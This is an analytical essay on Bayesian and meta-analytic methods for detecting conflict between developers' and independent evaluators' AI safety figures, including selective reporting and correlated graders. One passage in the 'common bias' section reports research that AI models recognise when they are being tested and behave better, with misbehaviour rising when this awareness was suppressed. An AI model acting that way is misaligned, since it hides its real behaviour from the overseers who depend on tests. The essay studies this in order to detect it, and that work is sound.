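*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical models to test results with several nested levels. A typical dataset contains repeated attempts at each question, questions within subdomains, subdomains within domains, and results from several AI models on the same tests. HiBayES estimates the effects at every level together, with a range of uncertainty for each, and compares alternative statistical models by how well they are expected to predict new data.

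The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement describes three trials on public benchmarks. The first estimated one AI model's performance across benchmarks of different sizes, and the second compared two AI models across subdomains. The third tested four AI models on GAIA, whose multi-step tasks they tended to solve either every time or never. A statistical model that let the success rate vary between tasks fitted those results better than one that did not.

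Ignoring the levels can produce false differences between AI models, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the levels by resampling whole groups of results, but its estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as those of the hierarchical models.

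The institute's announcement mentions no check for conflict between sources, and the levels it lists do not include the evaluator. The trials used only results from the institute's own testing software, so, according to a footnote, the institute makes no claims about the integrity of developers' reported capabilities. An analyst could add a term for the source, as in the formula above, but would still need one of the methods below to find a conflict. A related framework, the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, assesses the reliability of automatic graders within the same analysis that answers the main research question, so it could help separate a grader's bias from a source's. The HiBayES software is unfinished, and its *Getting Started* page warns users to expect bugs.

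*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) comes closer to comparing two versions of a result. It uses HiBayES-style models to test whether stopping an evaluation early changes its conclusions. For each setting, it pairs each question's score from a full run of 2,000 trials with its score from a shortened run, then pools the differences across settings. The same design would work for comparing a developer's results with an evaluator's if both had published their scores for each question. In this study, though, the shortened run is the first part of the full one, so the two sets of results are not independent.

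### Predictive checks

A predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the model. The analyst chooses a summary of the data, such as the developer's log-odds, and calculates a p-value, which is the proportion of simulated values at least as extreme as the real one.

In a prior-predictive check, the simulation draws the unknown rate from the prior. If the model is correct, the p-value is below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time, as it should be. But a vague prior makes almost any data plausible. Under the normal prior used earlier for the invented example, a developer could report any rate from roughly 0.1% to 25% and pass the check.

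A posterior-predictive check draws the rate from the posterior instead. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) describes it as the most widely used kind, but it is too lenient because it uses the data twice. The developer's figure moves the posterior towards itself before the analyst compares the two. In the invented example with one common rate, the check gives a p-value of 0.012 for the developer, whereas the surprise measure, which leaves the developer out of the prediction, gives 0.0004. If all three sources had measured one rate, the posterior-predictive p-value for the developer would fall below 0.05 only about 0.6% of the time.

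The problem is worse in a hierarchical model, where each source has its own rate and the developer's own data largely determine the estimate of its rate. A mixed-predictive check reduces the leniency by drawing a new rate for the source from the distribution of rates across sources. A cross-validated check removes the source's data before fitting the model. The following table gives the developer's p-value under each check in the invented example, first with one common rate and then with rates that vary between sources (standard deviation 0.5 in log-odds).

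| Check | One common rate | Rates vary between sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior-predictive | 0.012 | 0.54 |
| Mixed-predictive | Not applicable | 0.19 |
| Cross-validated | 0.0004 | 0.06 |

All the p-values in the last column are higher partly because the model now allows for differences between sources. But the fall from 0.54 to 0.06 within that column comes entirely from how the analyst runs the check. A report that a hierarchical model "passed its posterior-predictive checks" is therefore weak evidence that its sources agree.

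### Node-splitting

Statisticians often draw a complex model as a graph. Each node is an unknown quantity or a set of data, and arrows show which quantities depend on which. In 2007, Marshall and Spiegelhalter proposed splitting such a graph at one node to see whether the evidence on the two sides agreed. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to any node.

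The analyst replaces an unknown $\theta$ with two copies, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, and divides the evidence so that each item informs only one of them. A copy that has no prior from the rest of the model gets one chosen to have little influence. The analyst then fits both sides, draws many pairs of values from the two posteriors, and calculates the difference $\delta = \theta_a - \theta_b$ for each pair. The conflict p-value is

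$$c = 2\min\{\Pr(\delta < 0),\ \Pr(\delta > 0)\}$$

If the two sides agree, zero lies well inside the distribution of $\delta$ and $c$ is large. If nearly all the differences have the same sign, $c$ is close to zero, which indicates conflict.

Presanis and colleagues applied the method to 12 sources of data on HIV among pregnant women in Britain. Many of the sources measured only combinations of the quantities of interest, such as the infection rate among all pregnant women. They split off each source in turn and found two that conflicted with the rest. In one, 12 of 882 women had recently injected drugs, and in the other, 10 of 473 women who injected drugs had HIV. Together, these rates imply that women who injected drugs accounted for more than half of the infections among women born outside sub-Saharan Africa, but they made up only 4 of the 17 diagnosed cases in that group. Either source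 could be responsible, because each split compares one of them with evidence that includes the other.

In their second application, to the 2009 influenza pandemic, Presanis and colleagues found a conflict that had not shown up as poor fit. The full model fit the data, but only with an implausibly low estimate of the share of infections that caused symptoms. They split the model at the number of people with symptoms, comparing blood tests and prior evidence about how many infections cause symptoms against a health agency's estimates and data on severe cases. The conflict p-values were below 0.1 for children. For adults, there were too few blood tests to reveal a conflict.

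Splitting a model at many nodes risks false alarms, as does testing many pairs of figures. In a third application, Presanis and colleagues compared the growth of each of 30 rats with a prediction from the other 29. One rat had a conflict p-value of 0.003 by one method and 0.006 by another. After a Bonferroni correction for 30 comparisons, even the smaller value becomes 0.09. Presanis and colleagues suggest choosing a few splits based on the subject matter, or using methods that limit the share of false discoveries.

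### Separating developers from independent evaluators

An obvious way to split a model of safety figures is to separate developers' results from everyone else's. In the invented example, evaluators A and B together found 21 violations in 1,100 prompts, and the developer found 10 in 2,000. Each side gets its own copy of the violation rate, with a prior worth half a violation and half a harmless answer. The 95% interval is 1.2% to 2.8% for the independent evaluators and 0.26% to 0.88% for the developer. The developer's rate is higher in only about one pair of draws in 8,000, so the conflict p-value is about 0.0002. The developer's surprise makes the same comparison with a normal approximation, which gave 0.0004.

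In a larger statistical model, the analyst would make two copies of the violation rate for every combination of AI model and benchmark that both sides had measured. Other quantities, such as a benchmark's difficulty or a grader's error rate, affect both sides' results. If the analyst estimates those quantities from both sides' data, a developer's figures can indirectly influence the independent estimate, and the conflict will look smaller than it is.

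Presanis and colleagues handle such shared quantities with a "cut", which lets information flow in only one direction. The independent data would determine the benchmark's difficulty, and the developers' side would use that estimate without being able to change it. This seems the right choice when the developers' figures are the ones in question. The drawback is that any error in the independent estimate affects both sides, so the comparison may not reveal it. With enough data, the analyst could split the shared quantities as well, instead of using a cut.

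Some sources are hard to classify as developer or independent. A contractor is hardest to classify when a developer pays it and must approve its reports. The analyst can run the analysis with the contractor in each group in turn and report both results.

With several AI models, each split produces a set of differences rather than one. If they are roughly normal, the analyst can test them together with

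$$\Delta = \mathrm{E}(\delta)^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\delta)^{-1}\,\mathrm{E}(\delta)$$

and compare the result with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom for each difference. In another invented case, three developers' violation rates lie 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors below the independent ones, and the three gaps are independent. Then $\Delta$ is 6.77 and the p-value is 0.08. This test gives no extra weight to the fact that all three gaps favour the developers.

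### Power-scaling

Node-splitting requires new fits of the model. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, describe a cheaper method that usually needs none. The analyst raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ close to 1 and sees how far the posterior moves:

$$p(\theta \mid y, \alpha) \propto p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^{\alpha}$$

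Here the analyst scales the likelihood. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 is roughly like doubling the number of observations, and setting it to 0.5 is roughly like halving it. The analyst can estimate the new posterior by giving each existing draw from the original posterior a weight of $p(y \mid \theta)^{\alpha-1}$. The method also flags cases where the weights are too uneven for the estimate to be reliable.

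If the posterior responds to scaling the likelihood but not the prior, the data dominate, which is usually what an analyst wants. If it responds to both, the prior and the data may be in conflict. If it responds mainly to the prior, the data contain little information. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.05 on their measure of this response, which is about the value it would take if doubling $\alpha$ moved a normal distribution by 0.3 of its standard deviation.

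One power-scaling case study used a model that predicts men's body fat from 13 measurements. Every coefficient initially had the same prior, and all the estimates looked reasonable. Power-scaling flagged only the coefficient for wrist size, with a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so the wrist coefficient had to be larger, and the common prior had pulled it towards zero. With priors matched to each measurement's spread, the estimate changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and the prior sensitivity fell to 0.00.

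The same idea applies to each source's likelihood separately. *Bayesian Surrogate Training on Multiple Data Sources* (Reiser, Bürkner and Guthke, 2024) does this to control how much weight simulated and real measurements get in one model, though not to look for conflict. In the invented example with one common rate, doubling the weight of the developer's likelihood lowers the pooled violation rate from 1.24% to 0.99%. Doubling the weight of both independent evaluators' likelihoods raises it to 1.48%, and these opposite movements are the sign of conflict.

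The suggested threshold is a poor guide here. Doubling the developer's likelihood moves the pooled log-odds by 1.2 posterior standard deviations, about four times the 0.3 that the threshold corresponds to. Doubling A's moves them by 0.7 and doubling B's by 0.5, so all three sources exceed the threshold. Even if all three had measured the same rate, the developer's shift would exceed 0.3 about 40% of the time, because the developer has a third of the weight.

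In a hierarchical model, scaling the priors at every level can change the same quantity twice, so Kallioinen and colleagues scale only the top-level priors. Scaling the likelihood mimics more observations within each group, not more groups, so it can indicate roughly what would happen if an evaluator ran more prompts, but not if more evaluators took part. Kallioinen and colleagues also caution against adjusting priors until the diagnostic warnings disappear.

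### Score discrepancies

The method that Yang and colleagues introduced in November 2025 lets the analyst test for a particular kind of departure from the model. The analyst adds a parameter $\alpha$ that would allow the departure, with a value $\alpha_0$ at which the model is unchanged. The score discrepancy is the slope of the log density at that value:

$$S = \left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p(\lambda \mid \alpha)\right|_{\alpha=\alpha_0}$$

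where $\lambda$ is, for example, one source's true log-odds. A steep slope means that a small change in $\alpha$ would make that value of $\lambda$ much more probable.

Suppose the model says that sources' log-odds are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. If $\alpha$ multiplies the variance, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\lambda-\mu)^2}{\tau^2} - 1\right]$$

which is large for a source far from the centre in either direction. If $\alpha$ instead shifts the mean, the score is $(\lambda-\mu)/\tau^2$, and its sign shows the direction of the departure.

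To check one source, the analyst proceeds as follows.

1. Fit the model without that source and take many draws of the shared quantities, such as $\mu$.
2. For each draw, hold the shared quantities fixed, fit the source's own data and take one draw of $\lambda$.
3. Calculate the score for that $\lambda$.
4. Simulate many values of $\lambda$ from the original distribution and find the share whose scores are at least as large. This share is a p-value.
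5. Combine the p-values from all the draws.

The last step is necessary because the p-values vary so much between draws. In the invented example, with a between-source standard deviation of 0.5, a typical draw puts the developer 1.9 standard deviations from the centre, for a p-value of about 0.05, but individual draws give anything from 0.0005 to 0.7. The p-values are also not independent, because every draw uses the same data. Yang and colleagues combine them in two ways. The first method finds the smallest upper bound on the p-value that the ordered results support. The second, the half-Cauchy combination test, transforms the p-values so that the smallest ones have the most weight.

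Yang and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with five groups of ten observations. The true group means had a standard deviation of 5, and the researchers moved the mean of group 3 to create a conflict.

| Mean of group 3 | Half-Cauchy | Minimum bound | Node-splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.998 | 0.586 | 0.351 |
| 15 | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

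No other group had a value below 0.28 by any method. In a second simulation, with 30 groups of 50 observations, Yang and colleagues changed the means of three groups (3, 8 and 19) to 20. These had the lowest values by every method, from 0.035 to 0.072. None would be significant after a correction for 30 comparisons, so an analyst who did not know where to look could not have declared a conflict with confidence. Node-splitting did about as well in both simulations, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that it did worse.

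Their real application was a model of the severity of the 2009 influenza strain's third wave in the United Kingdom. It combined data on visits to general practitioners, hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths for five age groups. Node-splitting was difficult because parts of the model did not give a single answer when fitted alone. The researchers therefore added a parameter that let the numbers moving from one level of severity to the next vary more than the original model allowed. The table gives the minimum bound for the two sources with the lowest values, with the half-Cauchy result in brackets.

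| Data | 0–4 | 5–14 | 15–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care | 0.19 (0.30) | 0.17 (0.24) | 0.11 (0.15) | 0.10 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.06) |
| Hospital admissions | 0.22 (0.55) | 0.16 (0.28) | 0.13 (0.16) | 0.21 (0.46) | 0.20 (0.30) |

Every value for deaths and for visits to general practitioners was above 0.3. (The paper's text attributes a conflict at ages 15–44 to the general practitioner data, but in its table the low value belongs to hospital admissions.)

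The researchers had already checked the model's deviance, a standard measure of how badly a model fits each item of data. They found only a slight misfit, in the share of hospital patients in the two oldest age groups who went on to intensive care. The score discrepancies added a possible conflict at ages 15–44. They also suggested that the fault might lie in the intensive care data, the priors or the assumed steps between levels of severity, rather than in the assumptions about how many cases went unrecorded.

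This is a modest gain, and the evidence for it is not strong. The intensive care data have only two age groups, under 15 and 15 or over, so the three adult results are not separate confirmations. When Yang and colleagues simulated two datasets with no conflict, the lowest minimum bounds were 0.19 and 0.17. The value of 0.03 for people over 65 is well below that, but the values of 0.11 and 0.13 at ages 15–44 are less clear signs of conflict.

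For safety figures, the method's main attraction is probably that the analyst can choose which departure to test for. An analyst worried about self-serving error could add one parameter that shifts every developer's log-odds by the same amount. In the invented case with three gaps of about 1.5 standard errors, a test for a common shift gives a p-value of 0.009 if the gaps are equally precise. The chi-square test, which ignores direction, gave 0.08. The analyst must choose the shift before seeing the figures, as with any test.

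### Cost, calibration and what each method can identify

A well-calibrated check gives a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of cases when nothing is wrong.

| Method | Extra computation | Calibration | What it can identify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior-predictive check | None beyond simulation | Too lenient | A feature of the data that the model doesn't reproduce |
| Cross-validated check | One fit per source | Generally good | A source that the others don't predict |
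| Node-splitting | Two partial fits per split | Good if the difference is roughly normal, less certain with informative priors and small samples | Two bodies of evidence that disagree about one quantity |
| Power-scaling | Usually none | No stated false-alarm rate | A prior or source that moves the answer, and in which direction |
| Score discrepancies | One main fit, plus a small fit for every draw | Conservative, and fixed thresholds are not very informative | A chosen kind of departure at a chosen place |

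Computing time hardly matters for a dozen published safety figures, since any of these models would run in minutes. It matters more for the kind of model HiBayES handles, with results for thousands of individual questions. Power-scaling is a sensible first step for such a model because it can check every source and prior after fitting the model once.

A single split between developers and independent evaluators, declared in advance, is the best main test. It makes the comparison readers care about, needs no correction for multiple tests, and gives a p-value with a simple meaning. Node-splitting on individual developers or benchmarks, corrected for the number of splits, can then show where a conflict comes from. Score discrepancies are worth the extra work if the partial models don't fit well on their own, or if the analyst needs to know whether developers' figures are shifted in one direction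 or just more scattered than the model allows.

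## What can pooling across sources hide?

A shared model can hide a conflict as well as reveal one, because its pooled estimate depends on assumptions about how much weight each source deserves, how far sources may differ, whether their errors are related, and why some results are missing. The model can fit well and give a narrow interval even when one of these assumptions is badly wrong. The invented example with the rarer failures is useful for testing these assumptions. In it, the developer found 10 violations in 2,000 prompts, evaluator A found 12 in 600, and evaluator B found 9 in 500.

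### Weight and sample size

The strict shared model weights each source by its precision, $1/v_s$, so a source that runs more tests pulls the pooled rate closer to its own. Suppose the developer had run 20,000 prompts and found 100 violations, which is still a rate of 0.5%. Its weight would rise from 33% to 83%, and the pooled rate would fall from 1.24% to 0.63%, with a 95% interval from 0.53% to 0.75%. That is far below what either evaluator found, and the extra prompts would not explain why the developer's rate is lower than theirs.

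More prompts reduce sampling error but do nothing about source bias. If a source's bias has variance $b_s^2$, its weight should be proportional to

$$\frac{1}{v_s + b_s^2}$$

If the bias in the developer's figure has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, using ten times as many prompts would improve the figure's precision by only about 35%. Under the strict model, precision would improve tenfold.

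A simple check is to pool the figures again with equal weights, which gives 1.22% for either sample size. In the original example, this is close to the precision-weighted 1.24%, so the choice of weights makes little difference. With 20,000 prompts, the precision-weighted figure drops to 0.63%, and reporting it alone would hide how much it depends on the number of prompts the developer tested.

### Between-source variance

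A random-effects model drops the assumption of a single rate and lets the sources' true log-odds vary around a mean $\mu$ with between-source variance $\tau^2$. To estimate $\tau^2$, analysts usually start with Cochran's Q, which adds up the sources' squared distances from the precision-weighted mean $m$:

$$Q = \sum_s w_s (y_s - m)^2, \qquad w_s = \frac{1}{v_s}$$

If $k$ sources all measured one rate, Q would average $k-1$, its degrees of freedom. In the invented example, Q is 12.4 on 2 degrees of freedom, which has a p-value of 0.002. Two other statistics follow from it:

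$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_s - \sum w_s^2/\sum w_s}$$

Both are set to zero if Q is below $k-1$. This formula for $\tau^2$ is the DerSimonian-Laird estimator, which *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* describes as the most widely used. I-squared, the estimated share of the variation between figures that sampling error doesn't explain, is 84% here. The estimate of $\tau$ is 0.72, so the odds of a violation are about twice as high for a source one standard deviation above the centre as for one at the centre.

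The Cochrane Handbook, a guide for medical reviews, calls an I-squared between 75% and 100% "considerable", according to *Routine versus deferred percutaneous coronary intervention*. But I-squared doesn't measure how far apart the sources are. If all three parties had run ten times as many prompts and found the same rates, I-squared would rise to 98%, while $\tau$ would rise only from 0.72 to 0.78. *The power of integrating data* points out that these statistics also don't identify where the variation comes from.

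The random-effects estimate adds $\tau^2$ to every source's variance, which makes the three weights almost equal. The pooled rate is 1.22%, with a 95% interval from 0.51% to 2.91%. The same $\tau$ reduces the developer's surprise from −3.5 to −1.4, so the conflict disappears from a result that looks like a cautious compromise. The developer's low figure is the main cause of the large $\tau$ that makes it look ordinary.

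The analyst can avoid this circularity by leaving a source out of the estimate of $\tau$ as well as the prediction. Statisticians call the result a deleted residual. *Cross-language phonological activation in bilingual visual word recognition*, a meta-analysis in psychology, uses deleted residuals and treats those beyond about 1.96 as possible outliers.

| Source | Surprise with τ from all three sources (0.72) | τ from the other two | Surprise with that τ |
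| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | −1.4 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Evaluator A | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Evaluator B | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

The conflict returns, and only the developer's figure stands out. But two sources are too few to establish that $\tau$ is zero. A and B agree closely, yet a 95% interval for $\tau$ based on their figures alone extends to 2.4. With all three sources, the interval runs from 0.26 to 4.9.

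This problem is common when there are few sources. *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* reports that half of the meta-analyses in the Cochrane Library have only two or three studies, and that standard random-effects methods perform poorly with so few. The usual interval for the pooled rate treats $\tau$ as known. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification for random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* discusses an adjustment that uses a wider t-distribution and a different estimate of the variance. In the invented example, the adjustment widens the interval from 0.51–2.91% to 0.18–7.9%.

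An interval for the pooled rate also doesn't show what another tester would find. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that prediction is often the more important aim, and propose an approximate interval for the true effect in a new study. With three sources, this interval runs from practically zero to 99.8%, so the figures alone can't show how much honest testers typically differ.

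An analyst can more usefully report how large $\tau$ would have to be to remove the conflict. The developer's surprise falls below 1.96 once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.47. At that value, a source one standard deviation above the centre has 1.6 times the centre's odds of a violation. The analyst can then look for evidence on whether careful testers differ that much, for instance in several independent evaluators' results for other AI models.

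### Exchangeability

The random-effects model also assumes that the sources are exchangeable. Formally, the joint prior distribution of their true values is the same in any order:

$$p(\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_k) = p(\theta_{\pi(1)},\ldots,\theta_{\pi(k)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$. The observer may expect the sources to differ, but must have no reason beforehand to expect any particular one to be higher or lower. That is hard to accept for a developer with an interest in a low violation rate. An observer who thinks there is even a modest chance of self-serving error should expect the developer's figure to be lower on average. Higgins and colleagues say that exchangeability is inappropriate when important differences between studies are known, although it may still hold after the model accounts for them.

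To see what goes wrong, let each source's value be the true value plus a bias, $\theta_s = \varphi_s + \beta_s$. If the biases come from one distribution and are unrelated to the true values, the random-effects model estimates

$$\mu = \mu_\varphi + \mu_\beta, \qquad \tau^2 = \tau_\varphi^2 + \tau_\beta^2$$

The average bias becomes part of the pooled estimate, and the variation in bias becomes part of the between-source variance. Suppose all three parties in the invented example faced the same true rate, the evaluators had no bias, and the developer's bias was −1.35 in log-odds. The average bias would be −0.45 and its standard deviation 0.78. The developer's underestimate would then look like random variation among all three parties around a rate that is too low. Higgins and colleagues quote an earlier warning that treating systematic errors as independent and averaging zero "deserves extreme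 caution".

Results for several AI models can test the assumption that sources are exchangeable. If three sources are exchangeable, each is equally likely to report the lowest rate, so one low figure from the developer means little. But the developer would have only a one in 81 chance of reporting the lowest rate for each of four AI models, assuming that the four sets of results are independent. Separate random-effects analyses would miss this pattern because $\tau$ measures how much the sources differ but not which ones report lower rates. A statistical model with the common shift described earlier would capture it.

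Outside evaluators may not be exchangeable with one another either, since some have much less time to test than others.

### Independence

Multiplying the sources' likelihoods together, as the shared model does, assumes that their errors are independent. If $n$ sources have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, together they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

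independent sources. However many sources there are, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$.

Shared graders are one cause of correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges.

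Ambiguous items could cause some of this correlation, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of it. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern, with 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation averaged 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families reduces the correlation but doesn't make the judges independent.

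Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a formula from reliability engineering to show why more reviewers may not help. If reviewers share a blind spot that covers a fraction $\gamma$ of faults, and each independently misses a fraction $q$ of the others, the share that escapes $n$ reviewers is

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)q^n$$

Suppose graders from one family all miss the same 20% of harmful answers, and each independently misses 30% of the rest. One grader misses 44% in total and three together miss 22%, but adding more graders from that family can't bring the miss rate below 20%. Pairing one of them with a grader that lacks the blind spot and misses 30% of all harmful answers would bring it down to 13%.

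Even reviewers with nothing obvious in common may fail together on hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an older experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In the invented example, suppose A and B had both adopted a grading rule that the developer had not, and that the rule carried an unknown error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. Part of their agreement would then come from the shared rule, and allowing for its error would reduce the developer's surprise from −3.5 to −2.1. An error shared only by the outside evaluators can therefore exaggerate a conflict. If the developer shares the error too, the pooled estimate can look well supported when it is wrong.

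Correlated results don't show how the sources depend on one another. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes shared evidence, direct communication and shared background, all of which can produce the same correlation. With safety figures, the developer and the evaluator might use the same prompts, the evaluator might adjust its test after seeing the developer's result, or staff on both sides might have learned the same attack methods. Using new prompts would remove the shared evidence but not the other two kinds of dependence.

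Dependence between tests can be useful. Pilditch and colleagues explain that repeating a test with the same instrument can sometimes provide more support than using a new one, because consistent results increase confidence that the instrument isn't producing noise. Rerunning a developer's setup can therefore be valuable, but it can't reveal a fault built into that setup.

Listing what the sources share, such as prompts, graders, test software and access to the AI model, is a practical check. Ghanem and Al-Bander follow the rule that "unknown is not independent", which seems right here too. Shared access is easy to overlook. If every outside evaluator tests a version supplied by the developer, and that version refuses more often than the one on sale, all of their figures for harmful responses will be too low.

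When test questions leak into an AI model's training data, sources can also agree for the wrong reason, because every tester that uses the leaked questions will measure the same inflated score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes results on the original versions of public benchmark questions from its safety scores and uses reworded questions and new scenarios instead.

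### A bias common to every source

Some biases affect every available test. Suppose each source's figure is the sum of the target quantity, its own bias and sampling error:

$$y_s = \theta + b_s + e_s$$

The target drops out of any comparison between two sources:

$$y_s - y_t = (b_s - b_t) + (e_s - e_t)$$

Adding any constant $c$ to $\theta$ and subtracting it from every source's bias $b_s$ leaves the predictions unchanged. The data can therefore identify differences between biases, but not the biases themselves. Q, I-squared, $\tau$ and surprise do not depend on $c$, even if each source runs a million prompts.

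An AI model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would create this kind of bias. If recognition halved the odds of a violation in every test, the evaluators' combined rate of 1.91% in the invented example would correspond to 3.75% in ordinary use. The developer's figure would be too low by the same factor, so the conflict between the two sides would look the same as it does now.

There is some evidence that AI models do this. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. When researchers suppressed this awareness, misbehaviour increased. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was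 measured. These findings don't provide a value of $c$ that an analyst could apply to another model.

Opinion polls have the same problem until election day. *Evidence of Systematic Bias in 2008 Presidential Polling (preliminary report)* (2008) could determine only whether one polling agency was biased relative to another, because true opinion was unknown. If poll A favoured Obama more than poll B did, A could have been biased towards Obama or B towards McCain. After an election, analysts can compare every poll with the actual vote. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) uses past results to separate each pollster's lasting bias from the error that all pollsters share in a given election.

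Safety testers rarely have a real outcome to check their results against, as pollsters do on election day. They need evidence from outside the tests, such as records of how people use the AI model. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collects records of the AI Security Institute's own work with Claude Code, a programming tool, and examines whether models can distinguish them from test scenarios. It also warns that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because nobody would currently give a model many of the dangerous tasks outside a test.

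A Bayesian analysis will still produce a posterior for $\theta$, but the prior determines the part that depends on the common bias. If the prior gives that bias a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the 95% interval would still run from 0.7% to 4.9% even if A and B tested without limit and their combined rate stayed the same. If the model instead gave each source an independent bias, adding sources would wrongly narrow this interval.

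### Selective reporting

A pooled estimate includes only the results that somebody published. It treats the others as missing at random, which means that a result's value didn't affect whether it appeared. If a tester makes $r$ independent runs and publishes the lowest rate, the published figure doesn't have the ordinary density $f(y)$ but

$$r f(y)\left[1-F(y)\right]^{r-1}$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability of a result at or below $y$. The shared model wrongly uses $f(y)$.

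Suppose the true violation rate in the invented example is 1.9% for everyone, and the developer draws a new set of 2,000 prompts for each run. The developer would find an average of 38 violations per run, with a standard deviation of about 6.

| Runs | Average violations in the lowest run | Published rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 31 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 29 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 23 | 1.1% |

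If the developer published accurate numbers but only from the best of ten runs, with 29 violations, the pooled rate with A and B would be 1.63% instead of 1.90%. The surprise would be only −1.0, so no test for conflict would detect the selection.

Repeating the same test and reporting the lowest result would not easily explain the developer's 10 violations in 2,000 prompts. If the true rate were 1.9%, only about one run in 17 million would produce 10 or fewer. Even at 1.3%, close to the bottom of the evaluators' combined interval, only about one in 3,400 would. Choosing among different test setups can lower the reported rate much more. If the setups' true rates varied around 1.9% with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the best of ten would typically give about 0.85%, and about one setup in 80 would produce 10 or fewer violations.

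A common formula overstates the gain from picking the best of a few runs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, approximates the expected gain from the best of $N$ identical entries as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 50 entries and $\sigma = 6.34$ points, this gives 17.7 points, while the exact expected gain is about 14.3. For ten entries, the formula is about 40% too high.

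Correlation between the runs multiplies the gain by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which makes it smaller. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study this for developers that privately test several variants of an AI model and submit the best. In their illustrations, 27 correlated variants require the same statistical threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. Nobody outside the company knows how many variants there were or how similar they are, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a claimed lead could survive at each assumed minimum correlation.

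The correlation has to be calculated for the same score that is used for the ranking. For one family of model variants, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for an equal-weight average of two benchmarks. The smaller benchmark had 8.6% of the questions but produced about 91% of the average's sampling variance, so its lower correlation largely determined the result. When they resampled whole subjects instead of single questions, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92.

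Yang and Chen also audited 394 claims that one model was better than the next on a public leaderboard. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even before adjusting for selection. Hidden variants matter mainly for the few gaps large enough to pass an ordinary statistical test.

The most direct check is to run the selected configuration again on new prompts. In the invented case, the expected rate would rise from 1.4% back to 1.9%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this principle in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* to systems that search for the best prompt. They fix a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly split a separate set of questions, using one part to select among the candidates and the other to measure performance. In their experiments with eleven open models, correcting for selection could change whether the search appeared to improve on the default prompt.

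Outside evaluators can select results too. A group that publishes only its most successful attacks will bias the pooled rate upwards. If the developer also publishes only its lowest rates, the two selections may make honest measurements of the same AI model conflict.

### Categories that cancel and benchmarks that repeat

Pooling across categories can hide a conflict. In another invented case, a developer and an evaluator each run 1,000 prompts about fraud and 1,000 about chemistry. The developer finds 10 violations for fraud and 40 for chemistry, while the evaluator finds 40 and 10. Both report an overall rate of 2.5%, but within each category their rates differ by about 4.3 standard errors. The analyst should compare the categories separately, then combine the squared z-scores so that opposite gaps can't cancel.

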